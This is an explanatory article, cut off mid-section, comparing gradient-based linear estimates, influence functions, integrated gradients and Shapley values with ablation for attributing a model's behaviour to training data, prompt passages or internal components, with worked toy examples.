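# Attributing AI model behaviour to training data or inputs: linear sensitivity versus ablation

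## Two ways to measure what a factor contributes

Attribution in machine learning means tracing a model's behaviour back to its causes. The possible causes are the model's training examples, its input and its internal components. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that separate research communities have studied these causes largely in isolation and under different names, but with much the same techniques.

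Suppose a chatbot says that the town library closes at six. Its training data may have included an old web page with that closing time, or a search tool may have added a paragraph from the library's site to the prompt. A component inside the network may then have copied "six" from that paragraph into the answer. A *factor* is a training example (or a group of them), a part of the prompt, or an internal component to which one might attribute a behaviour.

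One way to find out how much a factor matters is to remove it and see what changes. The other is to work out how the behaviour responds when the factor weakens very slightly, then scale that response up to a full removal. The second way usually takes far less computation.

### Parameters, loss, gradients and activations

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes a text, cut into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and returns a score, called a *logit*, for every token that could come next. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20* (Thomas, 2025) uses a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 10.3, 7.6 and 9.9. Softmax gives the first token about 58%, the third about 39%, and the second the rest. Adding the same number to all three logits doesn't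 change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. This is one reason researchers often measure a behaviour as a *logit difference*, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one.

Training sets the function's many adjustable numbers, called its *parameters*. The *loss* measures how badly the model did on an example. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token (Lafayette College course slides, 2024). In the toy case, the loss is about 0.95 if the third token is correct and about 0.55 if the first is.

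The *gradient* of the loss is the list of its derivatives, one for each parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up a little. A *training step* takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient of their loss, and moves all the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers it:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ · Σ wᵢ ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θₜ)

Here θₜ is the parameters at step t, ηₜ is the step size (the learning rate), and ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θₜ) is the gradient of the loss on example zᵢ. The sum runs over the batch. The weight wᵢ is normally 1, so most textbooks omit it, but attribution depends on it. If wᵢ is 0 at every step, the model never learns from example i.

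*Activations* are the intermediate values that the network calculates between the input and the logits. They are computed anew for every input, while the parameters stay fixed after training. A prompt therefore changes the activations but not the parameters, a distinction that slides from Vassar College (2025) use to separate prompting from training. An internal component, such as a neuron or an *attention head* (a unit that carries information from one position in the text to another), affects the answer through the activations it produces.

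A *forward pass* computes the model's output from its input. A *backward pass* works back from the output through the same operations, applying the chain rule at each one and reusing the derivatives it has already computed. Because of this reuse, a single backward pass computes the derivatives with respect to all parameters, or all activations.

### The ablation effect and the linear estimate

A factor has a weight w, which is 1 in the intact system and 0 in the system without the factor. The behaviour at weight w, written f(w), has to be a single number, such as the loss on a test question or the log-probability of a particular answer. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses this notation for training examples, and it also works for prompts and components.

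The *ablation effect* is the change in the behaviour when someone removes the factor and runs, or retrains, the system without it:

f(0) − f(1)

The *linear estimate* takes the derivative at the intact system and multiplies it by the full size of the removal, which is 0 − 1:

−f′(1)

When the factor is a single training example or a single passage of the prompt, its ablation effect is called the *leave-one-out effect*.

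Suppose the factor is the old library page and f is the loss on the answer "six". In this invented example, the loss is 2.000 when the page has full weight in training and 2.003 when the model is retrained with the page at a weight of 0.99. The slope is about −0.3, so the linear estimate is that dropping the page would raise the loss by 0.3. Retraining without the page gives a loss of 2.2, so the ablation effect is 0.2. Gaps like this are common because the rest of the system can change in response to a removal.

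With n factors, w becomes a list of n weights, and removing one or more factors sets their weights to 0. The linear estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members, but measuring the group's ablation effect requires removing the whole group and running the system again.

Papers differ in the order of subtraction. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) defines the leave-one-out effect of a training example as the loss without it minus the loss with it. For a passage in a prompt, *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses the log-probability of the response given the whole context minus its log-probability without the passage. Since the loss is a negative log-probability, the two conventions agree, and a positive number means that the factor supported the answer. Some authors also reverse the weights, using 0 for the intact system.

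The meaning of a weight of one half depends on the factor. For a training example, it means that the example's loss counts half as much. For a component, "removal" often means replacement. In activation patching, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) describe it in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, researchers swap a component's activation for the one it has on a contrasting prompt, and an intermediate weight gives a mixture of the two activations. For a token in a prompt, an intermediate weight has no agreed meaning. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) reduce a token's weight by gradually masking the model's attention to it, and they warn that other implementations may lack the mathematical properties that their method needs.

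The linear estimate depends on how a token is faded. Two ways of fading it can agree at w = 1 and w = 0 and still have different slopes at w = 1. For example, replacing w with w² leaves both end points unchanged but doubles the linear estimate. The ablation effect depends on what "without the factor" means, but not on the path between the end points.

For that reason, researchers generally treat the ablation as the reference and judge the estimate against it. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) takes the change in test loss after retraining as the natural ground truth. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) argues that a resemblance between the gradients of a training example and a behaviour is not, on its own, evidence that the example contributed to the behaviour. It adds that removing the same data could have a different effect under a different training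 procedure.

The reference is also noisy when the factor is training data. Two models trained on identical data will usually differ because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random, so part of any measured change may come from chance. Averaging over many models reduces this noise, but according to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the number of models needed to estimate one leave-one-out effect to within a standard deviation of σ grows as 1/σ², so halving the noise takes four times the training. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the problem by fixing every source of randomness. This changes the question slightly, from how such a model would behave on average to how this specific model would have behaved.

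### What each measurement costs

To obtain the leave-one-out effect of each of n training examples, one must train n + 1 models, one on everything and one without each example. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, has 50,000 training images, which makes 50,001 training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom compute the exact derivative of the loss on one test picture with respect to all 50,000 weights for three to five times the cost of a single run. That is a saving of at least ten thousandfold. Their backward pass goes through the whole training process, step by step, and not merely through the finished network, hence the multiple. (Influence functions, an older method, approximate the same derivative without retracing the run.)

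The saving applies to one behaviour at a time, because each further test question needs its own pass back through training. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) look for ways to approximate many answers from fewer passes. With ablation, once someone has trained and stored the n + 1 models, a new test question requires only a forward pass through each of them.

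Ablation can therefore take less compute than exact derivatives. A company that bought text from ten suppliers might want to know how each supplier affected the model's result on each of a thousand test questions. The ablations take eleven training runs. Exact derivatives, at Ilyas and Engstrom's rate, would take as much compute as three to five thousand runs. If the company only needs the average result over the thousand questions, the derivative again takes less compute, because an average is a single number and needs only one pass.

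Removing passages from a prompt takes much less compute than removing training data, since nothing needs retraining. A context of forty paragraphs takes forty-one forward passes, one with everything present and one without each paragraph. This is manageable for a short prompt, and there may be no good reason to estimate the effects when one can measure them. The compute grows with longer contexts and finer divisions. Liu and colleagues note that computing all the leave-one-out effects can take orders of magnitude more compute than generating the response did. Removing each of n tokens in turn takes n model evaluations, while computing a gradient for all of them takes a constant multiple of the compute for one evaluation.

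Components are the most numerous factors. A state-of-the-art model may have billions of places where a researcher could intervene, according to *AtP* (2024), and each exact measurement takes a separate forward pass. Linear estimates for every component on a pair of prompts take two forward passes and one backward pass in total. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) adds that the number of passes also grows with the number of prompts. With 100 pairs and 10,000 components, exact measurement needs about a million forward passes, while the linear estimates need 200 forward passes and 100 backward passes.

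### Which questions concern a removal

Which measurement to use depends on the practical question. A developer who suspects that some training examples are mislabelled, or that an attacker planted them, wants to know how the model would behave without them. So does a developer who must make a model forget someone's records. Both want to know the effect of removing data, often a whole group of examples, which is what the ablation effect measures by definition and what a linear estimate predicts.

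Someone adjusting a mixture of training data wants to know instead whether to use a little more or a little less of each source. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes a procedure for this that runs the training algorithm for a number of steps, takes the derivative of the target objective with respect to the data weights, adjusts those weights slightly, and repeats. *GUILD* (2026), on collecting demonstrations for imitation learning, uses the same sort of derivative to find how changing each demonstration's weight would affect performance on the target task. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports using such derivatives to select training data and set learning rates, with models of up to two billion parameters.

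In these cases, the derivative directly measures the effect in question, with no need to extrapolate to the source's complete removal. An ablation would be less useful because it measures the effect of removing the source entirely, which doesn't establish whether using five per cent less of it would help.

People who ask which passage an answer rests on nearly always want to know what would change if the passage were removed. Liaw and colleagues mention three uses for this kind of attribution: crediting sources, cutting context that contributes nothing, and detecting some poisoning attacks, in which someone plants text to manipulate the model. Cutting a passage means deleting all of it. Similarly, someone who asks whether the library's paragraph produced the "six" wants to know what the chatbot would have answered without that paragraph, not what it would have answered if the paragraph had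 slightly less weight.

When choosing a component to study, the right measure depends on the purpose. To claim that a certain attention head copies the closing time, a researcher needs the effect of removing or replacing that head. To *steer* the model by adding a chosen vector to its activations while it runs, she can use the derivative if she keeps the vector small enough. Often, though, researchers first need only a shortlist. Derivative-based estimates can then be useful even if their sizes are wrong, as long as they put the components in roughly the right order. Zhang, Zheng and Wang call it a strong baseline to measure the exact effects of only the components with the largest estimates. This approach misses any component that has a large effect but an estimate near zero, because its exact effect is never measured.

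## Why the linear estimate and the ablation disagree

In the library example, the linear estimate was 0.3 but the ablation effect was 0.2. Such a gap can have two causes. The derivative may leave out how the rest of the system reacts to the removal. Or it may include every reaction but still predict the ablation effect poorly, because the slope changes as the factor's weight falls from 1 to 0. Adding the missing reactions to the derivative corrects the first problem but not the second.

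Removing a supporting factor lowers a score such as a logit, so it is easier to measure the effect as a drop, f(1) − f(0). The linear estimate of that drop is f′(1).

### Direct and total effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) uses the example of a birth-control pill that may promote blood clots through its own chemistry but also prevents pregnancies, which themselves promote clots. The *direct effect* is the pill's effect on clots if everything in between, including the number of pregnancies, stays fixed. The *total effect* also includes the effect of preventing pregnancies, so it may be much smaller. A trial that gave the pill to women at random and counted the clots would measure the total effect.

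In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) apply these definitions to components within a language model. To measure a component's total effect, they replace its activation and let all later components recompute. To measure its direct effect, they replace the activation but hold every other activation at its value in the intact run. An ablation therefore measures the total effect.

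A small model with *compensating feedback*, meaning a reaction that offsets part of a removal, makes the difference exact:

y = wa + g(T − y)

The factor contributes wa. The rest of the system pushes the output towards a level T, and g is the strength of the push. Training works roughly like this: when one example goes, the others still pull the model's prediction towards the value that suits them. Solving for y gives

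y = (wa + gT) / (1 + g)

If a = 2, g = 1 and T = 2, then y in the intact system is 2, which is already the target, so there is no push. If the factor is removed and the push is held at zero, y falls to 0, so the direct effect is 2. If the push can respond, y settles at 1, so the total effect is 1. In general, the direct effect is a and the total effect is a/(1 + g), so an estimate that leaves out the feedback overstates the total effect by a factor of 1 + g.

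The output of this model is linear in w, so differentiating the solved equation, which includes the feedback, gives a slope of 1 and an exact estimate.

If every factor meets the same feedback, leaving the feedback out inflates all the estimates in the same proportion, so their order stays the same. If the feedback differs between factors, the order can change. For example, a factor with direct effect a = 2 and feedback g = 1 has a total effect of 1, while one with a = 1.5 and g = 0.2 has a total effect of 1.25. A shortlist based on direct effects would wrongly rank the first factor above the second.

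The rest of the system can also amplify a removal, which corresponds to a g between −1 and 0. McGrath and colleagues had expected this kind of effect, since ablating a component removes its own contribution and may also break later components that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, they instead found that later components partly compensated for the removal (*self-repair*).

A derivative includes the feedback only if it is taken through the steps that produce the feedback. A backward pass through the whole network follows every route from a component to the output, so it includes the reactions of later components. Converting the component's activation straight into logits follows only the direct route and omits those reactions. With training data, comparing an example's gradient with a test question's gradient at the final parameters leaves out the refitting on the other examples.

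The direct effect is still the right quantity for some questions. Pearl points out that the pill's direct effect is a stable biological relationship, whereas its total effect depends on how likely the women were to become pregnant. He also mentions that a firm considering whether to hide a decision from a competitor needs to know the decision's effect without the competitor's reaction. Someone about to delete a training example can't keep the training procedure from responding to the deletion, so she needs the total effect.

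In a nonlinear system, the direct effect also depends on the level at which the other variables are held. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment has no direct effect if her aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero, but it has one if the aspirin is fixed at some dose. Pearl calls the effect *natural* when the aspirin is held at the patient's own untreated level and *controlled* when the researcher chooses the level. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland had defined the natural version in 1992 as the "pure direct effect". Holding a network's other activations at their values in the intact run corresponds to the natural version.

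McGrath and colleagues also give two small circuits in which the direct effect is large and the total effect is zero. In both, a component passes on its input u, so its activation x equals u, and a later component adds f, so the output is y = x + f. In the circuit they call *erasure*, f is −x, so y is zero whatever the value of x. In their self-repair circuit, f is zero when x equals u and f is u otherwise, so setting x to zero leaves y at u. A derivative that includes the later component is correctly zero for erasure, because y is constant. It fails for self-repair because f jumps from zero to u as soon as x changes, so y has no derivative at x = u.

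### A backup that starts late

A backup can also come on gradually, after part of the factor has gone:

y = 2w + 0.7 · max(0, 1.5 − 2w)

The main component contributes 2w, where w is its weight. The backup contributes nothing while the main contribution is at least 1.5, and supplies 70% of any shortfall below 1.5. At full weight, the slope of the output with respect to w is 2. This total derivative includes the backup's response, which is zero at that point.

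| Weight w | Output y | Measured drop | Drop predicted from the slope at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 1.35 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 2.00 |

The linear estimate is exact for the first quarter of the removal, and its error then grows. For the full removal it is 2, more than twice the true effect of 0.95. The slope at the ablated end gives 0.6, which is too small because the backup is active there and offsets most of each further loss. The true effect equals the average slope over the whole path. The slope is 2 over the first quarter and 0.6 over the rest, so the average is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.95.

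The linear estimate and the ablation disagree because the backup starts late, not because of its strength. If the threshold were 3 instead of 1.5, the backup would be active over the whole range of w, the slope would be 0.6 everywhere, and the derivative at full weight would predict the ablation effect exactly. Adding a second-derivative term at w = 1 wouldn't improve the estimate, because the function is straight on both sides of w = 0.75 and its second derivative at full weight is therefore zero.

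### Redundancy and kinks

Suppose that two paragraphs in the chatbot's prompt both give the closing time, and that either one is enough for the right answer. This is *redundancy*, and its simplest model is

y = min(1, w₁ + w₂)

With both paragraphs at full weight, the sum is 2 and y is 1. Reducing either weight slightly doesn't change y, so both derivatives are 0. Removing either paragraph entirely doesn't change y either, so the linear estimate is correct for each one. For the pair, it predicts a change of 0 + 0 = 0, but removing both lowers y by 1.

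Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, draw this same function as a small network to show a flaw in both gradients and single removals. Both methods give a score of zero to inputs that together produce the whole output. So even when a linear estimate and a leave-one-out effect are both zero, this is no evidence that the factor plays no part in the behaviour.

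Once the first paragraph has been removed, w₁ + w₂ is exactly 1, where the function has a kink. Lowering w₂ lowers y at a rate of 1, but raising w₂ has no effect. The function therefore has no single derivative here, only a slope on each side, and the slope for decreasing w₂ is the relevant one for a removal. Software that computes gradients still returns a single number at a kink, following a convention that may not match the direction of the removal. A trained network with continuous activations rarely lands exactly on a kink, but a full removal commonly crosses one.

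A kink just below the current value can also make the linear estimate far too large. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a unit that outputs zero until its input exceeds 10 and then outputs the excess. At an input of 10.01 the output is 0.01, so setting the input to zero lowers the output by 0.01. The slope there is 1, so multiplying it by the input gives an estimated drop of 10.01. At an input of 9.99 the same calculation gives zero. This calculation is a common attribution method called gradient × input, which *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes as a first-order approximation of the change from setting the input to zero.

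Redundancy can also occur in a smooth function. The function y = w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂ matches the kinked one when each weight is 0 or 1, and both of its first derivatives are also 0 at full weight. Its mixed second derivative is −1, and including that term in the estimate exactly predicts the drop of 1 from setting both weights to 0. In the kinked function, every second derivative at full weight is 0, so the same correction doesn't change the estimate.

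### When the estimate is too large and when it is too small

If f is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives its value at the ablated end from its value and slope at the intact end, plus a remainder:

f(0) = f(1) − f′(1) + ½f″(ξ)

where ξ is some weight between 0 and 1. Rearranging gives the error of the linear estimate:

f′(1) − [f(1) − f(0)] = ½f″(ξ)

A positive second derivative means that the slope shrinks as w falls from intact to ablated. For a factor that supports the behaviour, the linear estimate is then too large. This happens when compensation grows as the factor is weakened. The estimate is too small if the slope grows as w falls, which happens when redundancy runs out.

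The integral form of the remainder also covers functions with kinks:

f′(1) − [f(1) − f(0)] = ∫₀¹ [f′(1) − f′(w)] dw

The error is the gap between the starting slope and the slope at each later point, averaged over the path. When the curve is made of straight pieces joined at kinks, the error is the sum of each fall in slope multiplied by the weight at which it happens. In the backup model, the slope falls by 1.4 at a weight of 0.75, which gives an error of 1.05, the difference between the linear estimate of 2 and the ablation result of 0.95. If the same backup had started only at a weight of 0.2, the error would have been 0.28, so the same compensation causes a larger error when it begins earlier in the removal.

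If the two redundant paragraphs are faded together, so that both have weight w, the function is min(1, 2w). As w falls from 1 to 0, the slope rises from 0 to 2 at w = ½, and the linear estimate's error is −1. A single factor can behave in the same way if it supplies more than the system needs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, although removing the input would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

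When the slope both rises and falls along the path, the linear estimate's error depends on the difference between the average slope and the slope at full weight, so errors in opposite directions may cancel. The estimate can even have the wrong sign. If the late backup made up 150% of the shortfall instead of 70%, removal would raise the output from 2 to 2.25, but the slope at full weight would still predict a fall of 2.

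The sign rule is easier to use for explaining an error than for predicting one. Near full weight, the backup model is identical to y = 2w, which has no backup, so no derivative taken there can distinguish the two. To tell them apart, a researcher needs information about the rest of the path, either from a trial ablation or from slopes at lower weights.

When several factors are removed together, the second derivative along the path also contains a cross term for every pair. For 100 factors, there are 100 terms for the factors themselves and 9,900 for their interactions, counting each pair in both orders. Linear estimates that are accurate for single removals can therefore add up to a poor estimate for the group.

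### Averaging slopes along a path

Since the average slope gives the right answer for the backup, an obvious remedy is to compute slopes at several weights and average them. Sundararajan and colleagues developed this idea into *integrated gradients*. They choose a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and move in a straight line from it to the actual input x. The attribution to feature i is

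(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

which is the size of the change in that feature times its average slope along the line. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the whole difference between the actual output and the baseline output. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property *completeness*, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) credits it with giving meaning to the size and sign of the scores.

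If only one factor changes, completeness means that the path average equals the ablation effect, even if the slope changes abruptly along the path. In the backup model, three evenly spaced slopes (at weights of 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6) average about 1.07, which is much closer to the ablation effect of 0.95 than the original estimate of 2. But for one factor, a single ablation is a more direct way to get this number.

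Integrated gradients save computation when there are many factors. Sundararajan and colleagues report that the method needs 20 to 300 calls to the network. However, it fades all the factors together, so it divides up the difference between having all of them and having none. For the two redundant paragraphs, each slope is 1 while the shared weight is below ½ and 0 above it, so each paragraph receives ½. The two halves correctly add up to the effect of removing both paragraphs, but removing only one has no effect.

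The division depends on the path. If the first paragraph's weight is always the square of the second's, the path still runs from full weight on both paragraphs to zero on both, but the shares become about 0.38 and 0.62. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line on grounds of symmetry. They argue that two inputs with interchangeable roles in a function and equal values should get equal credit, and that among methods that integrate along one path, only the straight line guarantees this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) grants that several sets of axioms lead to the same straight-line method, but objects that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Symmetry is a reasonable basis for sharing credit, but it has no bearing on whether the resulting shares predict an ablation.

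Shrikumar and colleagues proposed a faster remedy, DeepLIFT, which needs only one backward pass. At each nonlinear unit, it replaces the derivative with the unit's change in output divided by its change in input, both measured from a reference input. A unit whose slope has fallen to zero still passes credit back, because its output differs from its reference output. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the chain rule doesn't hold in general for such ratios, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different attributions.

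### Averaging over subsets

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory and average the effects of whole removals instead of slopes. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes players joining a group one at a time in uniformly random order. A player's value is the average increase in the group's worth when that player joins. Shapley notes that his 1953 paper showed this to be the only solution that satisfies simple conditions of symmetry, efficiency and additivity. Efficiency means that the values add up to the worth of the full group, which is analogous to completeness for integrated gradients.

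One of his examples has a landlord with a cornfield and several landless peasants. He compares each peasant's Shapley value with a competitive wage, which equals what one more labourer adds at full production. The wage can be higher or lower than the value, depending on the shape of the production curve. Suppose there are two peasants and either can bring in the whole crop, worth 10. At full production the second labourer adds nothing, so the wage is zero. The Shapley values are about 1.67 for each peasant and 6.67 for the landlord. Each peasant gets some credit because, in one of the six possible joining orders, the landlord joins first and he joins second, adding the whole crop.

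*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) brought this value to machine learning under the name SHAP, with input features as the players. Zhang and colleagues list counterparts for training examples and neurons. Whichever of the two redundant paragraphs is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each has an average of ½ over the two orders, the same as with integrated gradients.

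The two averages don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs, x₁ is always the smaller input, so integrated gradients attribute the whole output to it. Shapley values split the output equally, because it rises from 0 to 1 only when the last input is added, and each input is last in half of the orderings. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

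| Measure | Either factor suffices: min(1, w₁ + w₂) | Both are needed: min(x₁, x₂) at 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear estimate at the intact point | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Ablation of each factor alone | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½ | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Ablation of both together | 1 | 1 |

The effect of a single ablation is what a factor adds when it comes after all the others. This is one of the contributions averaged in the Shapley value, and with n factors it occurs in 1/n of the orders. The remaining orders measure what the factor would add if some of the others were missing. Including them is useful for sharing payment among suppliers of training data, where it would be odd to pay two suppliers nothing because they delivered the same text. A developer who wants to know whether she can safely delete one of the two copies needs the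 single ablation, which has zero effect in this case.

Shapley values also take far more computation than integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be ordered in 10,000 factorial ways, and that even one sampled order takes 10,000 calls to the network. They also suspect that some of the inputs used, in which some features are present and others absent, are so unlike the training data that the network's responses to them distort the result. The same concern seems to apply to the half-faded inputs on a straight path and, to a lesser degree, to an ordinary ablation.

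## Influence functions: estimating how a model refits without an example

The leave-one-out effect of a training example includes how the model refits to the remaining examples. An *influence function* is a linear estimate of this effect that includes the refitting, to first order, without retraining the model. The technique comes from robust statistics, where researchers in the 1970s and 1980s mostly applied it to small data sets (one study from 1980 had 24 examples and 10 parameters). Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to machine-learning models with thousands of parameters.

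### The derivation

Suppose that training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimise the total loss, including any penalty on large parameters. Give example i a weight w and leave every other example at full weight. The objective is then

J(θ, w) = Σⱼ≠ᵢ ℓ(zⱼ; θ) + w · ℓ(zᵢ; θ)

Let θ(w) be the minimiser for a given w. The trained model is θ(1) = θ̂, and θ(0) is the model retrained without the example. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

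Σⱼ≠ᵢ ∇ℓ(zⱼ; θ(w)) + w · ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θ(w)) = 0

This holds for every w, so the derivative of the left side with respect to w is also zero. Changing w affects the left side in two ways. It changes how much example i's gradient counts, which contributes ∇ℓ(zᵢ). It also moves the minimiser, which changes the gradients of all the examples and contributes H · θ′(w), where H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of J. At w = 1, this gives

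H · θ′(1) + ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θ̂) = 0, so θ′(1) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θ̂)

A removal takes w from 1 to 0, so the estimated shift in the parameters is −θ′(1), or H⁻¹∇ℓ(zᵢ; θ̂). The chain rule turns this into a change in the behaviour f:

f(0) − f(1) ≈ ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θ̂)

If f is the loss on a test question, a positive value again means the example supported the answer. Koh and Liang differentiate with respect to an increase in the example's weight, which reverses the sign. Many papers average the training loss instead of summing it, which adds a factor of 1/n.

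The right-hand side uses only the trained model. The derivation assumes that θ̂ is a minimum and that H has an inverse. Both assumptions hold if training runs to convergence on a *strictly convex* loss with positive curvature in every direction, which has a single minimum.

### How the other examples resist

After example i is removed, the gradients of the other examples at θ̂ sum to −∇ℓ(zᵢ; θ̂) instead of zero, so further training moves the parameters in a direction that raises the loss on the removed example. As the parameters move, the other gradients change until they sum to zero again. In directions of high curvature they change quickly and the parameters soon stop, while in directions of low curvature the parameters move further. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts the initial nonzero sum into the distance the parameters must move. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as measuring the "resistance"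 of the other training points.

Accounting for curvature can change the sign of an attribution. For example, a model might have two parameters and a training loss whose curvature is 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The removed example has gradient (1, 1), and the test question has gradient (1, −0.1). The dot product of the gradients is 0.9, so the example seems to support the answer. But the estimated shift after refitting is (0.01, 1), because moving the first parameter further would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. The influence is 0.01 − 0.1 = −0.09, so the example works against the answer.

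Koh and Liang found the same kind of reversal in a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so when they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model classify a test image of a 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt. When they included the inverse Hessian, many of the training 7s turned out to be harmful.

### Nine copies of one point

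A model with a single parameter θ shows how accurate the estimate is. The training set is nine copies of the same point, each with a loss of ½(θ − 1)², and the training objective adds a penalty of ½θ². The copies pull θ towards 1 and the penalty pulls it towards 0. The gradient of the total is 9(θ − 1) + θ, which is zero at θ = 0.9.

At that value, each copy has a gradient of −0.1, and the curvature of the total is 10. The estimated shift from removing one copy is −0.1/10 = −0.01. Retraining on the other eight copies gives θ = 8/9, or about 0.8889, so the actual shift is about −0.0111.

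Removing one copy leaves a net gradient of size 0.1 at the old θ. The remaining eight copies and the penalty have a combined curvature of 9, so refitting moves θ by 0.1/9 = 0.0111. The influence function divides by 10 instead because it still includes the removed copy's curvature.

Statisticians call an example's share of the total curvature its *leverage*, h. Here h = 1/10, and the actual shift is the estimate multiplied by 1/(1 − h) = 1/0.9. The same correction is exact for linear regression with any number of parameters, where an example with inputs x and loss ½(xᵀθ − y)² has leverage h = xᵀH⁻¹x.

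An intermediate formula in Koh and Liang's derivation still includes this effect. It uses the curvature after reweighting, which for a full removal is H minus the example's second derivatives. Koh and Liang then drop those second derivatives because they keep only first-order terms. Keeping them would make the answer exact for the nine copies, but in a large model it would require a different inverse for every example.

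The linear estimate is too small because the compensation weakens as the removed copy's weight falls. If that copy has weight w, then θ(w) = (8 + w)/(9 + w), and the slope rises from 0.0100 at full weight to 0.0123 at zero weight. If there had been only one copy to begin with, θ would have been 0.5 and the leverage ½. The estimated shift would have been −0.25, half of the true shift of −0.5.

Removing one of the nine copies has an estimated effect of 0.00100 on the loss at an identical test point, and an actual effect of 0.00117. About two thirds of the gap comes from leverage. The rest arises because the test loss is curved, while the last step of the derivation treats it as a straight line.

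The leverages of all the examples in a linear regression add up to at most the number of parameters. If there are many more examples than parameters, the average leverage must be small, although a rare example can still have high leverage. Modern networks often have more parameters than training examples, so this limit doesn't guarantee a small average leverage for them.

### Koh and Liang's comparisons with retraining

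Koh and Liang tested the estimate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a logistic regression, a linear model for class probabilities, with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images, and chose a test image that it misclassified. They then retrained the model without each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on the test image's loss, removing one at a time. The predicted and actual changes in that loss matched closely. This is a favourable case, since the training loss is convex and there are seven times as many examples as parameters.

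A second test used a linear classifier with the *hinge loss*, which is zero once an example is classified with enough margin and rises linearly below that. Its second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, so the Hessian contained only the penalty term, with no contribution from the training examples. The influence function greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples. When Koh and Liang kept the trained parameters but replaced the kink with a very tight smooth curve, the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the results of retraining. A much looser curve still gave 0.91.

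They also trained a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which had not fully converged after 500,000 steps. Its Hessian did not have positive curvature in every direction, so they used *damping*, which replaces H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ = 0.01. Along a direction with curvature σ, this changes the multiplier from 1/σ to 1/(σ + λ). The change is small when σ = 1, but when σ = 0.0001 the multiplier falls from 10,000 to 99. Damping thus adds curvature that doesn't come from the training data, and it has the most effect in directions where the original curvature is close to zero.

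For the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence on a test image, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. That is encouraging for a network that violates the assumptions, but the test was relatively easy because it used only the images with the largest estimates, and Koh and Liang restarted training from the existing parameters instead of from scratch.

An estimate can be useful even when its size is wrong. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict hospital readmissions on about 20,000 patients, after removing most of the children from the data so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted. The model misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, each of the four training children had 30 to 40 times the estimated influence of the next most influential patient. Those four probably had high leverage on the coefficient for being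 a child, since no other patients could determine it. The estimates may well have been too small for that reason, but they still clearly showed the source of the error.

### Five sources of mismatch in neural networks

By 2022, researchers had found that influence functions often poorly predict the results of retraining neural networks, and Basu and colleagues had called influence functions "fragile". In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided the difference between the predictions and the results of retraining into five parts.

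The *warm-start gap* arises because a neural network's loss has many minima. An influence function describes how the current minimum moves when an example is removed, but retraining from random parameters may end at a different minimum, even if the example hardly mattered.

Damping causes the *proximity gap*. Adding λI to the Hessian is equivalent to adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² to the objective, where θˢ denotes the trained model's parameters. This penalty keeps the parameters near θˢ during refitting.

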